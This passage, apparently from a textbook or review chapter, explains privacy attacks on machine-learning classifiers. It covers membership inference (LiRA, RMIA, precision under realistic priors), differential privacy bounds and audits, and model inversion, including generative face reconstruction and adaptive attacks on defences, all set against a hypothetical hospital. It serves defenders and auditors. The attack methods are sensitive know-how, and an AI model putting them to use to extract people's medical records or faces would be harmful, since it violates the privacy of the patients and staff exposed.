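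An attack with higher average accuracy can also identify far fewer members at the low false-positive rates that matter. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, tested a quantile attack, which predicts a separate threshold for each record from non-member data. On a CIFAR-100 model, the attack had an accuracy of 80.5% but identified only 0.24% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. RMIA had an accuracy of 75.3% and identified 9.4% of members at the same false-positive rate.

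Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. If the hospital has 1,000 scans that it didn't use for training, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that one of them is wrongly identified as training data, and the result could change completely with a different patient. With 10,000 scans, the threshold would depend on ten. A smaller hospital could combine results from several trained models, or report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is a weaker test.

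### How likely a positive result is to be right

A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that most accusations are correct. As with the tumour alarms earlier, precision depends on how common the real cases are. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer use the formula

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The membership prior π is the probability, before the attack, that the record was in the training data. The game's coin flip sets it to 50%. For an attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the results per 100,000 people are:

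| Membership prior | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Suppose an insurer holds chest X-rays of 100,000 people, and the hospital trained its model on 1,000 of those scans. The attack flags 199 people, about half of whom were never in the training data. A colleague who knows that someone attended the clinic might start from a 50% prior probability that the person's scan was used, which would make a positive result almost conclusive, but the attendance they already know about is the most sensitive fact.

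For a single record, the attacker can multiply the prior odds of membership by LiRA's Λ. The unusual scan had a Λ of 90. With a prior probability of 1%, its odds rise from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of 48%.

Attackers also can't set the false-positive rate exactly. Unlike a tester, they don't know which records are members, so they have to estimate the threshold from shadow models. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues estimated thresholds this way for 256 CIFAR-10 models in each of three training set-ups, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. With a 1% prior probability of membership, online LiRA's precision averaged 94.7% on models with standard training. It fell to 66.5% on models with stronger measures against overfitting, and to 49.1% when the developers had also started from a pretrained model. For the second group, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%. The spread suggests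 that a very small number of models caused most of the excess, but an attacker wouldn't know whether the target was one of them.

### Recent results on classifiers

In its original tests, which appeared at a conference in 2022, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It remains a standard benchmark for attackers who can train many shadow models, but how well it works depends heavily on how the developers trained the target. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, varied the augmentation, meaning the random crops, flips and other changes that developers apply to training images. The table combines their results with those of Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, using the strongest version of LiRA in each case. The gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy,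 in percentage points:

| Dataset and model | Training | Test accuracy | Gap | Members identified at 0.1% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Standard | 69.3% | 27.5 | 15.8% | Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Stronger measures against overfitting | 68.2% | 11.5 | 3.1% | Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.6% | 6.3 | 10.3% | Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues |
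| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 4.7 | 3.5% | Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-V2 | The same measures, from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 1.7 | 0.8% | Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues |
| Road signs, ResNet-18 | Standard | 98.7% | 0.6 | 0.3% | Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | No augmentation | 76.6% | 23.4 | 19.6% | Rahmani and colleagues |
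| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Heavy augmentation | 89.2% | 5.8 | 0.18% | Rahmani and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Stopped early | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% | Rahmani and colleagues |

Measures against overfitting clearly help, and on CIFAR-10 they also slightly improved test accuracy. But the gap alone doesn't reliably predict leakage. The model with a gap of 17.7 points leaked almost nothing by this measure, while one with a gap of 6.3 points exposed a tenth of its members. The two teams ran LiRA differently, which may explain part of the difference.

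Starting from a pretrained model doesn't guarantee privacy either, as the leak from Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray network shows.

The table doesn't include the highest recent scores. In tests by Golbari and colleagues, RMIA scored 25.98% on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate one-tenth of the table's. They trained that model for 400 passes over the data and don't give its accuracy gap, so it is hard to say how much of the leak came from overfitting.

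White-box attacks are improving as well. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same internal activity in the model as the candidate image. It then runs an existing attack on the adjusted noise instead of the image. This raised AUCs from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88, and increased the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% more than tenfold. But a false-positive rate of 1% is too high for many uses. If 1% of the people tested were members, even an attack that found every member at this rate would flag about as many non-members as members.

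A low score can still mean that the attack was weak. Rahmani and colleagues found that, for a target trained with one type of augmentation, LiRA worked best when the shadow models copied the target's training exactly, as expected. For a target trained with heavy augmentation, copying the training made the attack worse. They suggest that so much randomness makes it hard to reproduce the augmented examples the target was trained on. A hospital that uses heavy augmentation should run LiRA both with shadow models that copy the target's training and with ones that don't, and report the higher score.

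## When membership inference harms someone

A patient identified in a tuberculosis clinic's training data could lose a job, but an employer would learn almost nothing from finding that patient in data on everyone in the city. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that membership inference is a weak threat to realistic classifiers, and that developers who give up accuracy to prevent it are usually making a mistake.

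### The case that the threat is weak

Their argument borrows from statistical disclosure control, the study of what published data reveals about individuals. It has four steps:

1. An attack does harm only if it reveals something new and sensitive, such as a diagnosis.
2. If the training data covers only part of a population, other people may share the details the attacker knows about the target. The target can then plausibly deny that the matching record is theirs.
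3. This doubt disappears only if the data is exhaustive, meaning that it covers everyone in the population. But then everyone already knows that the target is in it.
4. Even with exhaustive data, the attacker can't infer a diagnosis if the records that fit the target have different diagnoses.

They call the clash between deniability and exhaustive data the "membership paradox". They then list five conditions that an attack must meet to be a genuine threat:

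- **Disclosure potential.** The data is exhaustive, the sensitive value is unique among matching records, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible.
- **Little overfitting.** Training accuracy is at most 10 percentage points above test accuracy.
- **A competitive model.** Test accuracy is within 5% of the best published result.
- **Reliable accusations.** Precision is at least 95% when the membership prior is 10%.
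- **Feasible cost.** The attack doesn't need disproportionate computation, such as training several extra models.

### Does the data have to be exhaustive?

Taken literally, the first condition means that no membership inference attack could be a threat, however accurate it was. The condition requires exhaustive data, but according to the argument behind it, exhaustive data makes membership inference pointless.

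The paradox also holds only if outsiders know who belongs to the population. They do for a national census, but not for a tuberculosis clinic's patients. If the hospital trained a model on every patient the clinic ever saw, the data would be exhaustive but membership would still be secret.

Membership inference can also do harm when the training data isn't exhaustive. If the hospital used only half of the clinic's scans, anyone whose scan was included still attended the clinic. A person can plausibly deny that a record is theirs if the attacker knows only an age and a postcode, which several people share, but an attacker who holds the actual X-ray already knows whose it is. The attack could still be wrong about whether that X-ray was in the training data, but the precision condition already covers that.

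Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer concede that revealing someone's membership of a dataset from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction programme, can itself violate privacy. In such a dataset, they say, every member shares the same confidential value. This concession is hard to reconcile with requiring exhaustive data.

They also use two standards of proof. In one sentence, an attack has to reveal something "unequivocally", and in the next it has to shift the attacker's beliefs significantly. An attack that raises the probability of membership from 1% to 50% meets only the weaker standard, but an employer could easily reject an applicant on that basis.

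The argument holds for models trained on a general population, and the condition about prior knowledge is sound. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* similarly says that detecting membership doesn't by itself show a privacy risk, and that success with much less information about the patient would be far more worrying. Knolle and colleagues tested this on emergency-department records. Attacks were generally less successful when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, but some patients remained highly exposed.

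### What the review of attacks found

The critique covers 13 attacks in 61 attack-dataset pairs. The table lists the attacks roughly in order of publication and shows how many datasets met each condition. A dash means the original papers didn't report enough to tell.

| Attack | Datasets | Little overfitting | Competitive model | Reliable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-model classifier | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | High |
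| Loss threshold | 3 | – | – | 0 | Low |
| Confidence or entropy threshold | 6 | – | 1 | 0 | Low |
| Per-record threshold from shadow models | 2 | – | – | – | High |
| Test on isolated records only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | High |
| Change in loss after adding noise | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Moderate |
| Separate threshold for each class | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Moderate |
| Loss over the course of training | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
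| Score adjusted for difficulty | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Moderate |
| Loss compared with reference models | 4 | 1 | 1 | – | High |
| LiRA | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | High |
| Quantile attack | 4 | – | 0 | 1 | High |
| RMIA | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. The test on isolated records came close on handwritten digits, but it needed 50 extra models and identified only one member. The difficulty-adjusted score also met three conditions on the digits, but its precision was only 66%.

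These results are a fair criticism of how researchers test attacks, but they are weaker evidence that realistic models are safe, because two of the conditions concern the model the researchers chose to attack. LiRA failed those two because its developers tested it on overfitted or mediocre models, which leaves open how it would do against a better model.

The cost ratings also overstate the computing power attackers need. RMIA's rating is high, but the attack Knolle and colleagues ran with a borrowed reference model needs only an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

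### LiRA under realistic conditions

The re-evaluation by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues provides better evidence. The critique cites it as showing that LiRA's effectiveness "collapses". The averages below cover the same three groups of CIFAR-10 models as before, but at higher membership priors. The thresholds again come from shadow models and are set for an intended false-positive rate of 0.001%. The fixed-variance version of LiRA estimates one variance for all records instead of one for each record.

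| Training | LiRA version | Members identified | Precision at a 10% prior | Precision at a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Per-record variance | 3.99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Standard | Fixed variance | 2.91% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | Per-record variance | 0.22% | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | Fixed variance | 0.64% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
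| The same measures, from a pretrained model | Per-record variance | 0.08% | 70.8% | 91.5% |
| The same measures, from a pretrained model | Fixed variance | 0.08% | 83.5% | 97.2% |

The number of members identified fell enough that "collapse" is a reasonable word, but precision fell much less. Against the models with stronger measures against overfitting, fixed-variance LiRA identified about 160 of 25,000 members and passed the critique's 95% test. Those models had an accuracy gap of only 4.7 points and missed the requirement for competitive accuracy by less than half a point. Apart from the resources needed for the shadow models, this is very nearly the threat that, according to the critique, nobody has demonstrated.

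With a looser threshold, most accusations can be wrong. At an intended false-positive rate of 0.1% and a 1% prior, the per-record version had 5.2% precision against the pretrained models, so about 19 of every 20 accusations were wrong.

A single change to training can provide much of the protection against membership inference. In experiments by Rahmani and colleagues, random cropping alone cut the share of members that LiRA identified from 19.6% to 0.73%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also raised test accuracy to 84.3%.

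A hospital should be careful about relying on this. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues say that leakage may return when data is scarce, when some classes are rare, or when the training data differs from later data. All three are common in medicine. They also point out that a particular deployed model isn't safe just because LiRA flags different records in different training runs. A patient whose scan leaks from the hospital's model is no better off because another run would have exposed someone else.

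### Audits and simulated attacks

Some of the assumptions criticized as unrealistic are deliberate. Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways to run the same test. In audit mode, the tester knows which records are members and uses this to choose the best settings, because the aim is to measure worst-case leakage. In attack mode, the tester must choose them as an outsider would, using shadow models and similar data. LiRA, RMIA and the quantile attack were designed for audit mode, and many older attacks for attack mode.

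*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) likewise describes auditors as having the original dataset and the optimal threshold. Testing under these conditions is sensible for a hospital that can't know what future attackers will have, but the result isn't an estimate of how often a real attacker would be right.

In the LiRA re-evaluation, precision in audit mode was 100% on every model. With 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.001% is a quarter of a record, so the tester had to pick a threshold with no false positives. In attack mode, precision could be as low as 49.1% for pretrained models at a 1% prior. A hospital should report both figures and label each with its mode.

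### A few exposed patients

The critique relies mostly on averages, which can hide the leak of one person's record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, illustrates this with a deliberately absurd "name and shame" system, which outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. The system gives that person no privacy. But across a dataset of 50,000 records, it raises an attack's true-positive rate above its false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so it would pass a standard evaluation.

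Real models can behave a little like this. On CIFAR-10, Aerni and colleagues identified the most exposed record as training data 99.9% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the average across all records was about 4%.

Knolle and colleagues looked for patients who were highly exposed to membership inference in seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, with measures against overfitting. They calculated an AUC for each record by comparing the confidence of models trained with and without it, and gave each patient the highest AUC among their records. Every dataset had a few highly exposed patients, even though the attack performed close to chance overall.

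Larger models exposed more people. On a dataset of skin images, one in ten records had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the largest model, compared with none with a small network. Some groups were also more exposed than others. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency-department records, records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 2.3 times as often as in the whole dataset. In the mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often, although the model was trained only to predict breast density.

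If confidence follows two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 means that an attacker would identify the patient about 22% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The method may overstate the risk. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that models trained on overlapping halves of one dataset vary less than models trained on fresh data, which makes members and non-members look easier to separate. Their simplest correction would reduce an AUC of 0.95 to 0.88, and the 22% to about 7%. This probably overcorrects, because some of the variation comes from random choices in training, which the overlap doesn't affect. The exact number of highly exposed patients is therefore uncertain, but the finding that risk is very uneven seems solid.

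The hospital can't fix this just by deleting the most exposed scans. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) notes that such deletions often expose other records, an effect researchers compare to peeling an onion.

### Differential privacy as a cap

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

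Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, often around one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D include the patient's scan and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models that would make the attacker say "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

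TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This also limits how far a positive result can change the attacker's mind, because it can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε if δ is negligible. Ignoring δ, the limits are:

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest precision at a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) | 97% |

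At ε = 1, even a perfect attacker could identify barely more members than someone guessing at random. At ε = 8, the bound on the true-positive rate is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the attacker. The bound applies to every record, however unusual, and to attacks that nobody has invented yet, neither of which measures against overfitting can guarantee to cover.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a training method that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. The noise tends to reduce accuracy. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that even a 1% loss can have serious consequences in medicine, especially for rare diseases, and that useful values of ε reduce accuracy too much. Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which strong guarantees reduced accuracy only a little. The loss will depend on the task and the amount of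 data, so the hospital would have to measure it on its own model. Few hospitals seem to have done this; Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted these tools.

A defence can protect records well even when its formal guarantee is weak. Aerni and colleagues compared five defences without privacy proofs to a well-tuned version of DP-SGD whose ε was too large for a useful guarantee. All six models had at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and DP-SGD protected the most exposed records best.

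The hospital should also calculate ε for each patient, because a guarantee that applies to single records is weaker for patients who contributed several. A patient with five scans has a budget of 5ε. With ε = 1 per scan, the cap on an attack's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 15%. In clinical experiments by Knolle and colleagues, some patients exceeded the single-record limit at ε = 1.

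### Auditing the guarantee

A proof covers the training method as written, and the software may not follow it. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), which concerns the auditing of differential privacy libraries, explains how to check by turning the inequality around:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The proof gives an upper limit on ε, and a successful attack gives a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the proof or the code contains an error.

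Suppose the hospital's software reports ε = 1. An auditor creates a canary scan that is easy to detect and trains 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without. The attack labels the canary a member for 50 of the models trained with it and 5 of the others. These rates, 5% and 0.5%, imply an ε of about 2.3. Even after allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence, ε is at least about 1.2, so the reported value is too low.

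Few hospitals could train 2,000 models. One-run audits need less computation because they estimate leakage from a single training run, but Jälkö and colleagues cite work showing that these audits have fundamentally limited reliability. They also warn that real patients' scans may be more or less vulnerable than the canaries. An audit that finds no leak may have used a weak attack, so without a proof the hospital has only a lower limit on what its model leaks. Aerni and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of the five unproven defences had underestimated leakage about tenfold, partly because the attacks weren't adapted to the defence.

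## Model inversion and what counts as a successful reconstruction

In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and asks whether the model trained on it. In model inversion, the attacker is missing all or part of the record and uses the model to fill it in. Researchers use the name for three results that differ greatly in what they reveal:

| Result | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gets |
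|---|---|---|
| A sensitive attribute | The rest of a person's record | A guess at the missing field, such as a genetic marker |
| A likeness of a class | The class label, such as a person's name | An image that the model assigns to that class |
| A training record | The model, sometimes with similar public data | A close copy of one particular record |

As the hospital example showed, an image of a typical tuberculous lung reveals little, while an image of one person's face is a privacy risk. An image of an object can also matter if the model's purpose is secret. In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) test a military vehicle classifier, among others, and count it as a loss if an attacker can work out what the model recognises.

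Suppose the hospital also has a face classifier that unlocks its pharmacy for 500 members of staff, with one class for each person.

### Guessing a gene from a drug dose

The first model inversion attack, from 2014, concerned a linear model that suggests a starting dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The attacker knows a patient's dose, demographic details and medical history, and wants to know a genetic marker. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, describe the method. For each possible value v of the marker, the attacker computes

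r(v) = err(y, f(v, known details)) · p(v)

and guesses the value with the highest result. Here f is the model's suggested dose, y is the patient's actual dose, err is the probability of a gap that large between the two, and p(v) is how common the value is in the training data.

Suppose the model predicts a dose of 20 mg a week for a patient with a certain variant and 35 mg for the same patient without it, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg. The patient takes 21 mg, which is 4.6 times as likely with the variant as without. If 30% of patients have the variant, the attacker's estimate of the probability that this patient has it rises from 30% to 66%.

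This calculation doesn't depend on whether the patient was in the training data. The attacker uses a fact about people in general, that the variant lowers the dose they need, and could get the same answer from a medical textbook with the right numbers. Fredrikson and colleagues report that the attack predicted the marker about as accurately as a linear model trained directly on the original data, which is consistent with the attack exposing population statistics. The patient still loses some privacy, but leaving their record out of the training data wouldn't have protected them. Differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record, isn't meant to prevent such inferences either.

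The 2015 paper describes a clearer leak of training data, from decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys that included questions about infidelity and pornography. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and the online service hosting these trees published how many training records had followed each path. Suppose an attacker knows all but one of a respondent's answers, and the missing answer is to the tree's last question. If 12 records went down the "yes" branch and none down the "no" branch, a respondent from the training data must have answered yes. The counts don't prove how someone who never took the survey would answer.

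The attack that used these counts produced no false positives among people in the training data, but its precision was much worse for everyone else. This comparison is the right test for an attribute attack because only the difference between the two groups measures a leak of records. If the attack works equally well on both groups, the model has revealed a general pattern.

### Searching a generator for a face

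Trying every possible value works for a genetic marker but not for a face image, which has thousands of pixels. Fredrikson and colleagues instead started from an image and used gradients to adjust its pixels until the model identified it as the chosen person with high confidence. For the simplest of the three models they attacked, online workers shown the reconstructed image picked the right person from a line-up more than 80% of the time.

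The same search does badly on deep networks with colour images. It tends to find meaningless patterns that the network confidently assigns to a person, much like the Type I adversarial examples described earlier. *The Secret Revealer*, which introduced generative model inversion in 2020, solved this by searching only among images that look like faces. In outline, the attack has four steps:

1. Collect public photographs of other people and use them to train a generative adversarial network, or download one that somebody has already trained. Its generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into a face. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated faces from real ones.
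2. Generate many random faces, submit them to the target model, and keep the latent vectors whose faces score highest for the chosen person.
3. Improve each latent vector by gradient descent.
4. Keep the best of the resulting images.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, write the third step as

minimise L_cls(f(G(z)), y) + λ · L_prior(z) over z

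where f is the target model and y the chosen person. L_cls falls as the model becomes surer that the face belongs to y, and L_prior rises when the face looks artificial. λ sets the balance between them. As in PGD, the attacker leaves the model's parameters alone and follows its gradients. The perturbation budget has gone, and in its place is the requirement that the image be something the generator can produce.

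Peng and colleagues explain why the generator helps so much. The gradient with respect to the pixels is very noisy, and most of it points towards images that aren't faces. When the attacker passes it back through the generator, only the part that changes one plausible face into another remains. They measured how closely the pixel gradient aligns with the directions the generator can follow, using the cosine of the angle between them. For ordinary models, the alignment was only slightly better than for random directions. Averaging the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the face improved the alignment and made existing attacks stronger.

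### What the attacker needs

Most generative attacks assume white-box access and a supply of public images of the same kind as the private ones. The choice of public images matters a great deal. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) re-examined attacks on models trained to recognise 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA collection. With a generator trained on other celebrities from the same collection, an attack called PLGMI produced a recognisable likeness 73.7% of the time, according to an AI judge. With a generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of faces from Flickr, the figure was 48.5%. An attacker targeting the hospital's pharmacy door would probably have images more like those from Flickr.

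Because the generator was trained on faces, much of a reconstructed face could come from the generator rather than the model under attack. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic comparison of reconstruction attacks, checked this in two ways. The first was to replace the generator's training images with a less similar collection, which made the better attacks only moderately worse. The second was to train a model on a mixture of normal images and images with a black square in one corner. DeepInversion, an attack that uses no public images, reproduced the square clearly, so the square must have come from the model. A hospital could plant a similar mark to see whether an attack extracts anything from its own model. The mark would need to be in many images, though, so finding it again wouldn't show that the attack can recover a single photograph.

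An attacker with only black-box access can instead train a network that converts the target's confidence scores back into images, though the results tend to be blurry. The attacker can also use queries to the target to build a copy that behaves similarly, then run a white-box attack on the copy. Wen and colleagues found that the stronger attacks lost quality this way, especially on more complex images.

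Model inversion can still work when the model returns only a label. In one test by Ho and colleagues, a label-only attack on a CelebA model produced a recognisable likeness 72.9% of the time, close to the 73.7% for PLGMI with full access to the same type of network. The attackers in this test could submit any image they liked, whereas someone who can only stand in front of the pharmacy camera can submit a far narrower range of images.

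Many face-recognition systems aren't classifiers in this sense. They convert each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare it with stored embeddings, so a new nurse can register without anyone retraining the model. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs faces from these embeddings and reports success rates of 84% to 93% against systems designed to resist inversion. The person needn't have been in the training data, but the attacker must first obtain the embedding. If the pharmacy door works this way, the hospital's main concern should be its database of embeddings.

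### Scoring with a second classifier

Researchers usually judge a reconstructed face with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs but with a different network design. The reconstruction counts as a success if this classifier's top prediction is the person the attack was trying to reconstruct. The target model can't be used for this test because the attack searched for images that it would classify as that person. Using a different design is meant to rule out images that merely exploit a quirk of the target model.

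A second classifier can wrongly accept a reconstruction because adversarial examples often transfer between models, particularly models trained on the same data for the same task. To test how often this happens, Ho and colleagues attacked a model trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, and picked out the reconstructions that did not look like the right person. The second classifier accepted 89.04% of these failures as the target. As a control, they paired real photographs of strangers each with a random celebrity, and the second classifier accepted only 0.94% as matches. With a different design for the second classifier, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%.

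The control shows that the second classifier doesn't accept faces indiscriminately, but it is an easy test. A random stranger has about a 1 in 530 chance of matching a random celebrity, whereas the attack's images were optimised to resemble one. Some of the failures may have the right hair, jaw or skin tone without being recognisable. Real photographs of lookalikes would have been a better control, because they would show how much of the 89% comes from partial resemblance and how much from patterns that are meaningless to people.

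To decide which reconstructions had failed, Ho and colleagues showed each one to Google's Gemini 2.0 with four real photographs and asked whether they showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini said yes to 93.8% of matches and 4.4% of non-matches. They used it to re-examine 27 set-ups, including four with defended models. These are some of the results for undefended models:

| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's images | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini | Failures that the second classifier accepted |
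|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Flickr faces | 95.9% | 34.5% | 94.6% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Artistic portraits | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | Other CelebA faces | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | Flickr faces | 88.7% | 48.5% | 88.5% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | Flickr faces | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

In the first row, the second classifier accepted 98.2% of the images that Gemini accepted and 94.6% of those it rejected. An image that passed the second classifier therefore had a 35.3% chance of being a real likeness, barely higher than the 34.5% for all images. KEDMI's two success rates are similar mostly by coincidence, since the second classifier rejected more than half of the good images and accepted 41% of the bad ones.

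Gemini also makes mistakes. When Ho and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of reconstructions, Gemini accepted 22.9% of the images that people had rejected. Another comparison with human judgement gave false-positive rates of 15.1% for Gemini and 43.7% for the second classifier. The 43.7% figure is well below most of the figures in the table, perhaps because people saw a different mix of attacks. The standard score is clearly inflated, but 89% shouldn't be taken as the usual error rate.

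The inflation also distorts comparisons between defences. Ho and colleagues ran the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), a standard generative attack, on several versions of one FaceScrub model:

| Defence | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 28.7% |
| Training only the later layers on private data (TL-DMI) | 34.2% | 25.1% |
| Removing a shortcut between layers (RoLSS) | 43.5% | 19.5% |
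| Negative label smoothing (NegLS) | 16.6% | 10.5% |

TL-DMI prevents 60% of successful reconstructions as measured by the second classifier, but 13% as measured by Gemini. Most of the apparent protection came from the second classifier no longer counting failed reconstructions as successes, which doesn't protect the people in the photographs.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

As with adversarial examples, a low score may also mean that the attack was weak. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, noticed that researchers often test new defences with PPA's published settings, even when the defence changes the gradients that PPA follows. They made two small changes, multiplying the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, by ten and replacing the loss.

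NegLS shows why the loss matters. It trains the model to be extremely confident, which interferes with the gradients. As in the earlier example of gradient masking, the gradient of the ordinary loss almost vanishes when p, the confidence in the chosen person, is close to 1. One of the replacement losses borrows the defence's own trick and sets the goal for p at about 1.05 instead of 1. At p = 0.9999, the gradient with respect to that person's logit is then about −0.05 instead of −0.0001, and the search can continue. (PPA's usual loss was also designed to avoid vanishing gradients, but it didn't work well against this defence.)

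Smith and colleagues tried the standard attack and two adapted versions on each model and reported the strongest result. Apart from one model that they included as an experimental tool, measured leakage on FaceScrub rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The table gives success rates according to the usual second classifier:

| Defence | FaceScrub, standard attack | FaceScrub, strongest attack | CelebA, standard attack | CelebA, strongest attack |
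|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| BiDO, which limits how much the inner layers retain about the input | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Trap-MID, which plants decoy patterns for the attack to find | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |

The largest increase, from 10.5% to 69.2% for NegLS on FaceScrub, didn't carry over to CelebA, where the result barely changed and NegLS had offered less protection to begin with. The changes also helped less with IF-GMI, although leakage from the NegLS model still rose significantly. Overall, leakage rose for 25 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset.

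The developers of NegLS had tested a higher learning rate and a different loss separately. The weakness appeared only when Smith and colleagues combined the two.

Smith and colleagues then changed the judge. They scored the same images from the standard attack with a second classifier that had gone through adversarial training:

| Target model, FaceScrub | Usual second classifier | Adversarially trained second classifier |
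|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Mild adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Both judges recognise real photographs well, with accuracies of 96.9% and 93.3%, but their scores differ on which model leaks more. The undefended model leaks almost twice as much as the one with strong adversarial training by the usual score, but about half as much by the other.

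Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual score misses visible facial features when the target has learned robust ones. This is plausible because adversarial training makes networks rely on features that people can also see. However, each judge gives its highest scores to models trained similarly to itself, as expected if the images fool networks that share the target's features. Some of the 90.1% may therefore be the same kind of inflation that Ho and colleagues found. To settle this, people or a judge like Gemini would have to evaluate the images.

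### Overstated and understated at once

One team finds that standard tests exaggerate leakage, and the other finds that they underestimate it. Both can be right, because the measured success rate rises when the judge is too lenient about what counts as a likeness and falls when the attack's search is poor.

Which error is larger seems to depend on the model. The standard attack already works fairly well on an undefended model, so false positives dominate and the measured success rate is too high. Many defences disrupt the standard search, so it misses more that a better attack could find. They also make failed images less likely to fool the second classifier. Among the four defended models that Ho and colleagues examined, this classifier accepted between 15% and 41% of failures, compared with 83% without a defence. Standard tests therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit of a defence, because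 they make the undefended model look more vulnerable than it is and the defended one less vulnerable.

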